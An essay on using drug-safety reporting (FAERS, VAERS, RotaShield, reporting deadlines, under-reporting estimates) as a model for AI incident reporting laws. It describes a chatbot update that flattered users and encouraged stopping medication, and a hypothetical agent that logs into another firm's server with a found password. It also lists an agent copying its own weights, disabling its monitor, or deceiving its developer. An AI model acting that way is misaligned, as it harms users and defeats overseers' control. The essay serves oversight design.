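# Drug-safety signal detection as a model for AI incident reporting

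## How drug-safety reporting works and why it is proposed for AI

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Regulators collect reports of health problems from patients, clinicians and drug companies in large databases, which they search for effects that were unknown when the product was approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this work for drugs and shares it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for vaccines. The practice dates largely from the 1960s. People who work on AI regulation have begun to cite it as a model because AI products also reach millions of users after testing on a much smaller scale.

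### What trials miss

A new drug usually reaches the market after trials in a few thousand people, which is enough to find common side effects but far too few to find rare ones. If a harm affects each user with probability p, the chance that a trial of n people contains no case of it is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. Ultrasound enhancing agents, for example, are tiny gas-filled spheres that doctors inject to sharpen images of the heart. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* (Strom, Spetko and colleagues, 2026) gives the long-accepted rate of serious reactions as roughly one in 10,000 to one in 15,000. At the higher rate, a trial of 3,000 people would have 0.3 cases on average and about a 74% chance of having none. A 95% chance of at least one case would take about 30,000 participants, and a single case would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, because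 people fall ill during trials for many reasons. At the same rate, a million uses after approval would produce about a hundred cases.

Lakhan (2026) points out in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* that trials are also short and draw on a narrow range of people. The two disasters that most shaped drug regulation had less to do with rare harms than with who took part in the tests, or with the lack of any test.

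In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold the syrup without checking its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. American law did not require a safety test, and the FDA could seize the stock only because the label called it an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Systematic reporting of harm from drugs already on sale came a generation later.

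Drug-safety reporting began because of thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in Europe and elsewhere from 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. The drug caused severe limb malformations in thousands of children. The harm was not rare among women who took it in the early weeks of pregnancy, but the tests before sale had not covered them. Individual doctors noticed the pattern. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride described the malformations in a letter to *The Lancet* and asked whether other readers had seen them, but no international body existed to collect the answers. In 1962 the United States required drug companies to report adverse reactions to approved drugs to the FDA. In 1968 the World Health Organization set up a programme through which countries share individual case reports, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*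 (2025), a draft from CIOMS, the council that writes much of the field's guidance. The programme's database, VigiBase, now takes in reports from more than 100 countries.

### Events, reactions and signals

An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is an event that the product caused or is reasonably suspected of causing. Drug-safety databases collect adverse events, so a report does not show that the product caused the harm. The VAERS guide to interpreting vaccine reports explains that American infants receive many of their vaccines between two and six months of age, when they are also at the greatest risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death. Some will suffer one of these soon after an injection by coincidence. Agencies still want these reports because a doctor with one patient can rarely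 tell a coincidence from an effect.

"Serious" is a legal category, while "severe" describes only intensity. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* lists the outcomes that make a report serious: death, life-threatening illness, a new or longer hospital stay, permanent disability, and a birth defect. A severe migraine that passes by evening is not serious. Fainting after an injection is usually neither severe nor serious, but it becomes serious if the patient hits their head and spends the night in hospital. The study *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* found that only a small proportion of reports of fainting and dizziness met the legal criteria.

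A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm. It is strong enough to justify an investigation but well short of proof. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of drugs with potential signals. Its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's place on the list does not mean the agency has found that the drug carries the risk, and that patients should not read it as advice to stop treatment.

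### FAERS, VAERS and the 2026 merger

Until March 2026, the FDA kept reports on drugs and biological medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Lakhan counted 32.8 million reports in it on 11 March 2026. FAERS has received more than two million reports every year since 2018. The annual total peaked at 2.36 million in 2022 and was about 2.1 million in both 2024 and 2025, although late reports will raise the last two figures.

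Patients and clinicians can voluntarily report adverse events directly to the FDA, while drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* distinguishes companies' "expedited" reports, which concern a serious event missing from the drug's label, from their other reports, which they submit on a slower schedule. Lakhan found that health professionals accounted for 48.8% of reports and consumers for 48.0%, but the new public dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions under "healthcare professional", so these figures are a poor guide to how many clinicians reported directly.

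Most reports in FAERS describe serious or fatal events. Lakhan classified 54.6% of reports as serious but not fatal, 8.8% as deaths and 36.5% as non-serious. Strom and colleagues published yearly counts in which serious and fatal reports together made up 67% of the total in 2014 and 57% in 2024. People rarely report minor side effects such as dry mouth, and the rules for companies give priority to serious events. Anyone searching FAERS for a new and serious harm must therefore distinguish it from about 1.2 million other serious or fatal reports a year, some of which describe only the course of the disease that the drug was meant to treat.

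The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) dates from 1990. According to its website, anyone may submit a report, health professionals must report certain events, and manufacturers must report every event that comes to their attention. Most reports concern mild effects such as fever or a sore arm, according to the CDC. *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines* counted 16,611 reports between 2015 and September 2025, of which 3,313 (19.9%) were serious. The serious share differs between vaccines, and VAERS has no typical number of reports per year. According to *Updated profiling of COVID-19 vaccine adverse events using VAERS case reports*, Pfizer's original COVID-19 vaccine alone drew 315,466 reports in 2021, 101,300 in 2022 and 23,045 in 2023.

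On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency said it had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year, and that AEMS would cover every product it regulates by the end of May. AEMS absorbed FAERS and its data at launch, much as FAERS had taken in an older system's data in 2012, but the FDA still calls the drug data FAERS. The public can now see reports in close to real time. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the duty to report did not change.

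VAERS, by contrast, remains in place, although some press accounts reported otherwise. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, headlined its article *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, and Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system* called VAERS defunct. The mistake was easy to make because the FDA's own press release lists VAERS among the "legacy systems to be replaced". A note beside that entry states that the FDA will display VAERS data in AEMS and that it manages VAERS with the CDC. Fiscus (2026), in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, written for an association of immunisation managers, adds that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and requirements have not changed. In September 2026 the VAERS site still described the two agencies as joint managers.

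### One report, from intake to action

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Some infants who received it developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Suppose a doctor treats one of these infants in hospital in early 1999 and sends a report to VAERS. The steps below follow that report through the procedure as the agencies have described it in more recent years.

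**Intake.** A contractor working for the two agencies enters the form into the database and sends the doctor a letter with an identification number for submitting more information, according to an archived CDC page, *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Because the infant was in hospital, the report counts as serious and VAERS staff ask for further records, as CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data* explains. The manufacturer may have reported the same infant, in which case somebody has to spot the duplicate so that the illness isn't counted twice.

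Coders translate the doctor's words into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international vocabulary that the drug database also uses. Analysts can count reports of "telescoped bowel" and "intussusception" together only after coders assign them the same term. The term records what the reporter described, which may differ from a confirmed diagnosis.

Analysts screen reports for product-event pairs that appear more often than expected. They usually use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A single report of intussusception would change the result very little, but by June 1999, nine months after approval, VAERS held ten such reports for RotaShield, according to The Washington Informer.

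**Case review.** Clinicians then read the reports one at a time. They check whether an examination confirmed the diagnosis, how many days passed between the dose and the first symptoms, and whether the infant had another condition that would explain the blockage. They dismiss many apparent signals at this stage because they find duplicate reports or an obvious alternative cause.

Reports that hold up under review justify a study using data that don't depend on who chose to report. The CDC can use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the health records of a known population, to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The ten RotaShield reports led to further studies of this general kind.

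**Action.** The CDC suspended use of the vaccine in July 1999, the month after the ten reports were noticed and before anyone had proof. The manufacturer recalled it a few months later, once other studies had confirmed the signal. For drugs, the FDA can require a label change, impose a risk-management programme, or order more data.

The biostatistician Susan Ellenberg described RotaShield to The Washington Informer as the "poster child" for VAERS, but it was a favorable case for the system. Intussusception is a distinctive illness that a doctor is unlikely to miss, and it came soon after an oral dose with a known date. A reporting system would have more difficulty detecting a drug that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks in elderly patients over five years, because the heart attacks would be neither distinctive nor closely tied to the date of a dose.

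### The proposal for AI

In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior academics to help the state plan its approach to generative AI. Their working group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, devotes a chapter to adverse event reporting, which it defines as a system that collects information about harmful events from mandatory and voluntary reporters. It cites FAERS and VAERS as precedents alongside schemes in aviation and cybersecurity, so drug-safety reporting is one of several models. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which events count, what information a report must contain, who reports, and who receives the results.

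Proponents of AI incident reporting argue that developers and users know things about harms in practice that governments do not, and that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do wrong. Reports would let regulators learn of harms they had not specified beforehand. Early reports might also lead companies to fix a fault before it causes an expensive accident, and a common format would make it easier for government and industry to work on the same problem. Proponents expect the cost to be modest, since a company pays to report only when something has happened.

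The last of these claims is the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues list the staff needed to read and investigate reports as one of the difficulties. They cite a cost estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for a federal scheme covering cyber incidents, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost. They also concede that compliance can be low even where the law requires reports, as with vaccine reactions. They present reporting as a complement to controlled trials and large studies, which is also its role in medicine.

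They recommend starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, which regulators would widen as they learn. Developers would have to report these harms, and users could choose to. This would make unexpected harms harder to find, because a list of known harms will exclude unknown ones. VAERS addresses this problem by accepting reports of any event from anyone, while legally requiring health professionals to report only certain events. An AI reporting system could do the same, but it would then have to rely on voluntary user reports to find most unexpected harms, and it could not apply the narrow criteria to those reports.

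In a further departure from drug practice, Bommasani and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer who tests enough before release, and publishes a summary, could be exempted from mandatory reporting. Drug companies get no such exemption. They must report even after running large trials, because the reports exist to catch what the trials could not. If pre-release tests of AI models miss the same kinds of harm as trials do, the developers who had tested most would no longer have to report the harms their tests had missed.

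### Three classes of harm

Whether the analogy holds depends on the kind of harm. Routine harms, such as a sore arm after a vaccination or a chatbot inventing a fact or a court citation, are frequent enough to produce a steady flow of reports. Nobody needs a database to discover them, but a database can show that one version of a product is worse than the last.

A rare recurring harm is uncommon per use but happens repeatedly across a large population. Examples are the serious reactions to ultrasound agents and intussusception after RotaShield. A possible AI example is a chatbot conversation that encourages a user in crisis towards suicide. Families in the United States have sued AI companies over deaths they attribute to such conversations. These deaths are adverse events in the strict sense because they followed use of the chatbot, although the parties dispute whether it contributed to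 them.

No report can exist of a harm that has never happened. Every drug harm was once unprecedented, and before the first affected births, no search of any archive could have linked thalidomide to malformed limbs. For AI, the usual example of an unprecedented harm is a pandemic that someone engineers with a model's help. Bommasani and colleagues describe harms that could be severe and in some cases irreversible, and say experts disagree about how likely they are. Before such a harm occurs, a reporting system could at most hold reports of precursors, which are milder or incomplete events, such as near misses, that show a graver one is possible.

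Drug harms appear one patient at a time. The first cases are terrible for the people affected, but they allow a regulator to protect everybody else. Cases in ten infants were enough to stop RotaShield. An AI catastrophe might happen without a few early cases to warn regulators. The following sections examine each step of the drug model and which of the three classes it can handle.

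## Deciding what must be reported and how fast

A drug company must report a harm to the FDA quickly if the outcome was serious and the drug's label doesn't already warn of it. Companies must report nearly all other harms too, but they have months to do so. Designers of an AI reporting system must also decide which events need fast reporting, which is harder because some of the most alarming AI events injure nobody.

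### The rules for drugs and vaccines

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a section of the federal regulations, contains the American rules for drugs already on sale. An event is serious if it results in any of the outcomes the CDC lists for vaccine reports, from death to birth defects, except that a disability need only be persistent or significant, not permanent. An "important medical event" may also count as serious if, based on medical judgment, it may endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Examples include drug dependency and convulsions that do not lead to a hospital admission.

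An event is "life-threatening" only if it put the patient at immediate risk of death as it happened. A reaction that might have killed in a more severe form does not qualify, so a mild allergic rash is not life-threatening just because some allergic reactions are fatal.

The company then compares the event with the drug's current label. An event is unexpected if the label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the label lists hepatitis, a case of hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is still unexpected because it is more severe. If the label lists only strokes, inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected because it is more specific. Even an effect that could be predicted from the drug's pharmacology is unexpected until the label lists it.

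A company must send the FDA a "15-day Alert report" for any event that is both serious and unexpected, within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information from any source in any country. It must also investigate the case and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it. Other events go into periodic reports, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter for the first three years after approval, and within 60 days of the end of each year after that. An event that reaches the company just after an annual cut-off can therefore take about 14 months to reach the FDA.

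The gap makes sense for a company that hears on the same day about a patient with dry mouth, which the label lists, and a patient with liver failure, which it does not. One more case of dry mouth changes nothing for doctors or patients, and the FDA needs only the running total. Until somebody acts on the liver failure, doctors will keep prescribing the drug with no reason to check for it. The rule is weaker for grave harms already on the label, because a listed reaction that kills people also goes into the periodic report, even if it has become more common since the last one.

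A drug company's duty to report covers more than ordinary side effects. It includes accidental and deliberate overdoses, drug abuse, withdrawal, and the failure of a drug to work. The company must report an event that a patient or doctor sends in even if it doubts that the drug was responsible, and filing a report is not an admission that it was. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to report harms that followed a user's misuse of its model, even if the user had broken its terms.

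The European Union uses a simpler test. Under Article 107 of its medicines directive (Directive 2001/83/EC), companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU, whether or not the drug's label lists the reaction. European regulators therefore learn of a known but deadly reaction within 15 days, while the FDA might not see the report for a year. But the EU rule also produces more 15-day reports, many of them about harms that doctors already know.

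In the United States, the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires clinicians who give vaccines to report the events in an official table if they begin within a set time after the dose, along with any reaction that the manufacturer lists as a reason not to give further doses. The table includes intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, within 21 days of a rotavirus vaccine and anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, within seven days of most vaccines. Reports of other events are normally voluntary. For COVID-19 vaccines under emergency authorisation, clinicians also had to report every serious event, whatever its apparent cause, and any mistake in giving the vaccine, even if it harmed nobody.

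### When the fast track fills up

Fast reporting is useful only if the people who read the reports can pick out the ones that matter. The best evidence on this comes from drugs still in clinical trials, which fall under a separate rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. (A company files an IND, or investigational new drug application, before it tests a drug on people.) The company running the trial must send the FDA an expedited report of any serious and unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused. According to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, the deadline is 15 days, or seven if the patient died.

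The FDA office that handled cancer and blood drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited safety reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 70 every working day. In 2010 the agency rewrote its definitions to reduce the number of uninformative reports. To check the result, FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin drew 160 reports at random from those the office received in 2015 and judged 22, or 14%, informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016).

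Mezher gives more detail on the other 138. Of the whole sample, 54% described events that the companies' own trial documents already listed as expected. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, meaning that the event was serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. The auditors classed 16 of those 38 as anticipated, meaning that such patients often develop the illness without the drug, which leaves the 22.

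With only 160 reports, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 20%. If 14% is about right for a typical year, the office had to find about 2,400 useful reports among 15,000 others. Cancer patients suffer many serious events from their disease, so other offices may have received a higher share of useful reports. The figure does not apply to FAERS either, because companies reporting on approved drugs follow different rules. But the trial rule was stricter than the one for approved drugs because companies had to suspect the drug before reporting, which should have kept irrelevant reports out but did not.

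The 2010 revision did not reduce the volume of reports, and the number per drug rose slightly afterwards. The auditors blamed differences between countries' rules, unclear thresholds for reporting events in aggregate, and fear of liability, which pushes companies towards filing because a missing report can count against them in court, while an unnecessary one rarely will. Later attempts to fix this have been piecemeal. Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017), in *Sponsors’ and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety*, noted that most reports were still uninformative after a trial-quality organisation had issued recommendations in 2013. Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports*, listed serious events to anticipate in lung cancer patients. In December 2025, 15 years after the first attempt, the FDA issued new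 final guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, which RQA's summary (2025) describes as an attempt to reduce "over-reporting".

Companies can also be slow with the reports that matter most. Researchers analysed 1.6 million drug reports that companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014. According to BioPharm International, 160,383 of them, about one in ten, missed the 15-day limit, and 40,464 of those late reports involved a death. The longer a report was overdue, the more likely it was to involve a death, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers suggested that companies were taking extra time to verify deaths, which the rules do not allow. A deadline therefore does not guarantee a manageable number of reports or a prompt warning about the most serious cases.

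### Narrow duties or broad reports

The two most developed proposals for AI respond to different risks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, mainly want to keep an agency from being overwhelmed by reports. After reviewing 21 studies and comparing 11 existing reporting systems in medicine, transport and computer security, they recommend that AI developers at first be required to report only narrowly defined, high-severity events, such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behavior and security breaches. Users and businesses that build on the models could report less severe harms voluntarily. The agency would review the criteria regularly and widen them as it gained experience.

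Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, are more concerned about harms that nobody thought to define. They propose that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. The scheme's operator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged, because many similar reports may point to a fault in the system even if each one means little on its own.

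Dai and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the chatbot had begun to flatter them, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Its tests before release had missed the problem, and hardly any of the complaints would have met a drug regulator's definition of serious. Dai and colleagues add that the complaints succeeded partly by luck, because flattery from a chatbot is funny and easy to share. Accounts of users who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation appeared on Reddit at about the same time but led to no comparable response.

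The FDA audit is only a partial argument against broad reporting. The FDA's reviewers had to treat each expedited report as a possible alarm, so every useless one took up their time. A system that looks for patterns, by contrast, can detect a fault more easily from 500 complaints than from five. But more reports do not correct an error that the reports share. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to game the reports, as they do when they flood a product with hostile reviews, and more reports of that kind make the result worse. They also accept that too few people may report. A search for patterns can also miss a single report of something grave among thousands of others. Drug regulators therefore keep a list of designated medical events, which they review even when there is only one report.

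Like the California proposal, narrow duties leave most unexpected harms to voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues keep their list open, since "emergent malicious behavior" can include things nobody has seen yet, but they warn that voluntary systems miss events even where the law protects reporters from liability. The developer usually has the best evidence of harms outside the mandatory tier, but would have no duty to share it. If its staff learned from chat logs that a fault had caused a thousand small harms, they could lawfully keep quiet. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that a narrow start "could focus scarce regulatory resources on more speculative harms".

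The FDA's Sentinel system has been cited as a precedent for starting AI incident reporting with a narrow scope and expanding it later. The precedent is imperfect because Sentinel searches health records for harms rather than collecting reports. Its early limits restricted the questions FDA staff asked of those records but did not reduce what companies had to report.

Dixon and Frase (2024) had earlier made an intermediate proposal in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which would combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists. They argue that each is inadequate alone, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They also want an independent body to investigate significant incidents.

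The drug rules also combine narrow and broad duties. The fast track limits which outcomes qualify but not which causes, so a company must report a death within 15 days even if nobody had imagined that the drug could kill in that way. Companies must still report everything below that level, but they have more time. An AI version could require developers to send quarterly counts of the complaints they receive, by type, with a random sample of full cases, since it could not demand a separate file for every wrong answer from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The counts and samples would supply the patterns that Dai and colleagues want without filling the fast track, although they warn that a developer running its own scheme may ignore or conceal the results. The agency would therefore need its own public channel to check the developer's counts.

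### What the law requires of AI companies

Four sets of rules now matter most for general AI incidents in Europe and the United States. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power.

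Two of the dates have changed. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
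|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not in practice: the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm, plus a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, for companies that have signed |
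| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | No: starts 1 January 2027 |

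The weights in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, while the EU code requires one within five days whether or not anyone is hurt. The AI Act also requires stronger evidence of causation than American drug law. A provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, whereas a drug company must pass on a reported death even if it considers the death a coincidence.

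None of the four uses the drug rules' test of whether a harm is already known, and it would be difficult to add because AI models have no label. The nearest equivalent is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. The FDA approves a drug's label, but developers write their own system cards, and a statement that the model "may give inaccurate information" could make almost any harm count as already known. The drug rules on severity and specificity would prevent this, because a general warning about inaccuracy would not cover a model that tells people to double their dose of a blood thinner. Developers would also have to keep a separate list of known harms for each version, since an update can introduce a fault within days.

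### Three cases under a drug-style rule

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. The user checks with a pharmacist and takes neither. Nobody was harmed, so strictly this is not an adverse event, let alone a serious one. A rule modeled on drug-safety reporting would put it in the periodic report at most.

A single harmless mistake by a model doesn't need an urgent report. What matters is how often the model makes it, and a count shows that better. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, software that writes up medical appointments. The comments showed that the scribe tended to make errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, though no single comment would have justified an alarm. A regulator can also collect such errors deliberately, as the emergency rules for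 COVID-19 vaccines did by requiring clinicians to report harmless mistakes.

The second case is a man admitted to hospital with a psychotic episode after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot. The hospital admission makes the event serious, and it is also unexpected unless the developer's documents describe this harm. The developer would have 15 days after learning of the event to report it. It would not have to decide whether the chatbot caused the episode, which could take months.

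Some link to the chatbot is still necessary. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in ten of them went into hospital each year, there would be about 27,000 admissions a day, almost all of them unrelated to its use. Drug companies have the same problem with common medicines, but they have to report only the cases they hear about, usually from somebody who suspects a connection. An AI rule could expressly require a report when a patient, relative or clinician tells the developer that the system may have contributed to the harm. Leaving that judgment to the developer would be riskier, given how slowly some drug companies have reported deaths.

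In the third case, a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to fix a software fault. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to another firm's server, reads a few directories and leaves without changing or copying anything. On an outcome scale, this ranks with the medication advice and far below the hospital admission. Under a drug-style rule, it would go in the periodic report or be left out, and the drug definition of "life-threatening" expressly excludes what might have happened. On the annual schedule for drugs, the agency could learn of the break-in 14 months later.

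This ranks harmless intrusions too low. Mild drug reactions can be left off the fast track because a drug that causes many of them will usually cause some severe ones too, and those will be reported quickly as separate cases in separate patients. The harm from an intruding agent depends largely on which system it enters. Behavior that did nothing on a small firm's server might shut down a hospital network, and the developer may be running thousands of copies of the agent at once. If a regulator waits for a serious outcome, the first one might also be the worst.

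Of the laws in the table, only the EU code would likely cover this case, and only if the breach counted as serious. Article 73 requires actual harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. California's law would apply only if somebody was injured or the agent had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

### A test of outcome and potential

Other fields do require reports of events that harmed nobody. Among the systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare is one for near midair collisions, which pilots and air traffic controllers must report although the aircraft never touched. Drug law has a limited version in its "important medical events", which count as serious because of what they might lead to without treatment. An AI rule could extend the idea by putting an event on the fast track if it met either of two conditions:

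- **Outcome:** somebody suffered a harm on the serious list, a patient, relative or clinician suspects that the system contributed, and the developer's documents do not already describe a harm of that kind and severity.
- **Potential:** the same behavior could have harmed many people at once, or caused damage that nobody could reverse, if one circumstance had been different, such as the target, a safeguard or the speed of a human response.

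The bar for potential harm is deliberately higher than the bar for actual harm. If any event that might have hurt one person qualified, every piece of bad medical advice would go on the fast track, and the agency would soon have too many reports, as the FDA's cancer office did. Actual harm to one person will still reach the agency through the outcome condition. Limiting the change to one circumstance also keeps people from treating an event as potentially catastrophic because of a chain of unlikely steps.

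Under this test, the medication advice stays in the periodic report unless an update has made the model give the same dangerous dose to everyone who asks, which could harm many people within a day. The hospital admission qualifies for faster reporting because of its outcome. The agent's break-in qualifies if the same actions against a different target would have caused widespread harm. An agent that opened a page someone had left public by mistake would not qualify, since it got past no safeguard and might do the same on any website without causing harm.

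Whether an incident could have caused harm is much more open to interpretation than whether it did, so a rule based on potential harm could lead to both over-reporting and under-reporting, as seen with drugs. Developers afraid of liability might report every unusual event, while those afraid of publicity might decide that an incident could not have caused serious harm. A regulator could reduce disputes by listing acts that always qualify, such as an agent breaking into an outside system, copying its own weights or disabling the software that monitors it. It could also repeat the FDA's audit every year, checking a random sample of fast reports and publishing the share that proved informative. If the share fell to 14%, the regulator would need to shorten the list.

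Fifteen days is also too long when the agent may still be running. Gailmard and colleagues point to shorter deadlines elsewhere, including 72 hours for personal data breaches in Europe and one day for crash data from developers of automated driving systems. A developer can rarely explain an incident that quickly, but it could send a short notice within 72 hours, saying what the system did and whether it had stopped. The full account could follow within 15 days, much as drug companies follow an Alert report with further information.

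The potential condition will always be harder to check than the outcome condition. Medical records can confirm that a patient was admitted to hospital, but an auditor who reads about a harmless break-in can confirm only what the agent did and which safeguards it got past. Regulators have to estimate separately, from precursors, how likely such an event is to lead to a disaster.

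## Getting reports and estimating how many are missing

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the databases meant to collect them. Even where the law requires a report, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with the product and decide that reporting is worth the trouble. Regulators can still learn a good deal from incomplete reporting if about the same share of harms goes unreported for each product they compare, but the shares often differ.

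### Measuring what is missing

A reporting database doesn't show how many cases went unreported, so researchers estimate the number by finding a second source that contains nearly every case in some population, such as a health system's medical records, and checking how many of those cases also reached the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

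Doctors were not consistently better at reporting serious reactions. In five general-practice studies, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. Across nineteen studies that each followed one serious reaction to one drug, the median was 85%. These medians weight small and large studies equally, and every study is at least 20 years old.

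Figures for single illnesses vary much more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada's monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

For American vaccines, the best estimates come from the CDC. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of VAERS reports per million doses by the number of cases per million doses in the health records of the Vaccine Safety Datalink. It does this for anaphylaxis after seven vaccines and for Guillain-Barré syndrome after three. In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. The table gives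 some of the results.

| Event and vaccine | Cases per million doses (health records) | Reports per million doses (VAERS) | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, seasonal influenza | 1.53 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis, measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | 5.14 | 1.31 | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 H1N1 pandemic influenza | 2.11 | 1.6 | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2012–13 seasonal influenza | 4.94 | 0.59 | 12% |
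| Guillain-Barré, 2009 H1N1, civilian men aged 17–44 | 6.08 | 0.93 | 15% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 H1N1, military men aged 17–44 | 6.08 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Guillain-Barré, human papillomavirus (HPV) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% |

The 64% for the HPV vaccine deserves little weight. The health records contained only one case in 2.8 million doses, so the true rate could be more than five times higher, which would lower the share to about 12%. VAERS also counted cases that began up to 200 days after the dose, while the health-record study stopped at 42 days. The military figure is based on five reports and the civilian figure on eight. Several of the low figures are probably a little too low, because manufacturers know how many doses they distributed but not how many clinics threw away.

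The share reported is far smaller for mild events. Miller and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which VAERS had received reports of fewer than 1% of rashes after the MMR vaccine but 68% of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine. So no single multiplier can turn VAERS counts into true totals, because the factor would be about 1.3 for anaphylaxis after the H1N1 vaccine and more than 100 for a rash after MMR. Some reports also describe events that only coincided with vaccination.

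Researchers can estimate the total number of cases from two incomplete lists, using a method called capture-recapture. Suppose that hospital records list 50 cases of an illness, a reporting system lists 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The reporting system has picked up 40% of the hospital's cases. If it picks up other cases at the same rate, its 40 reports represent about 100 cases in all. The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If the doctors who code cases carefully are also the ones who send reports, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missing cases too small.

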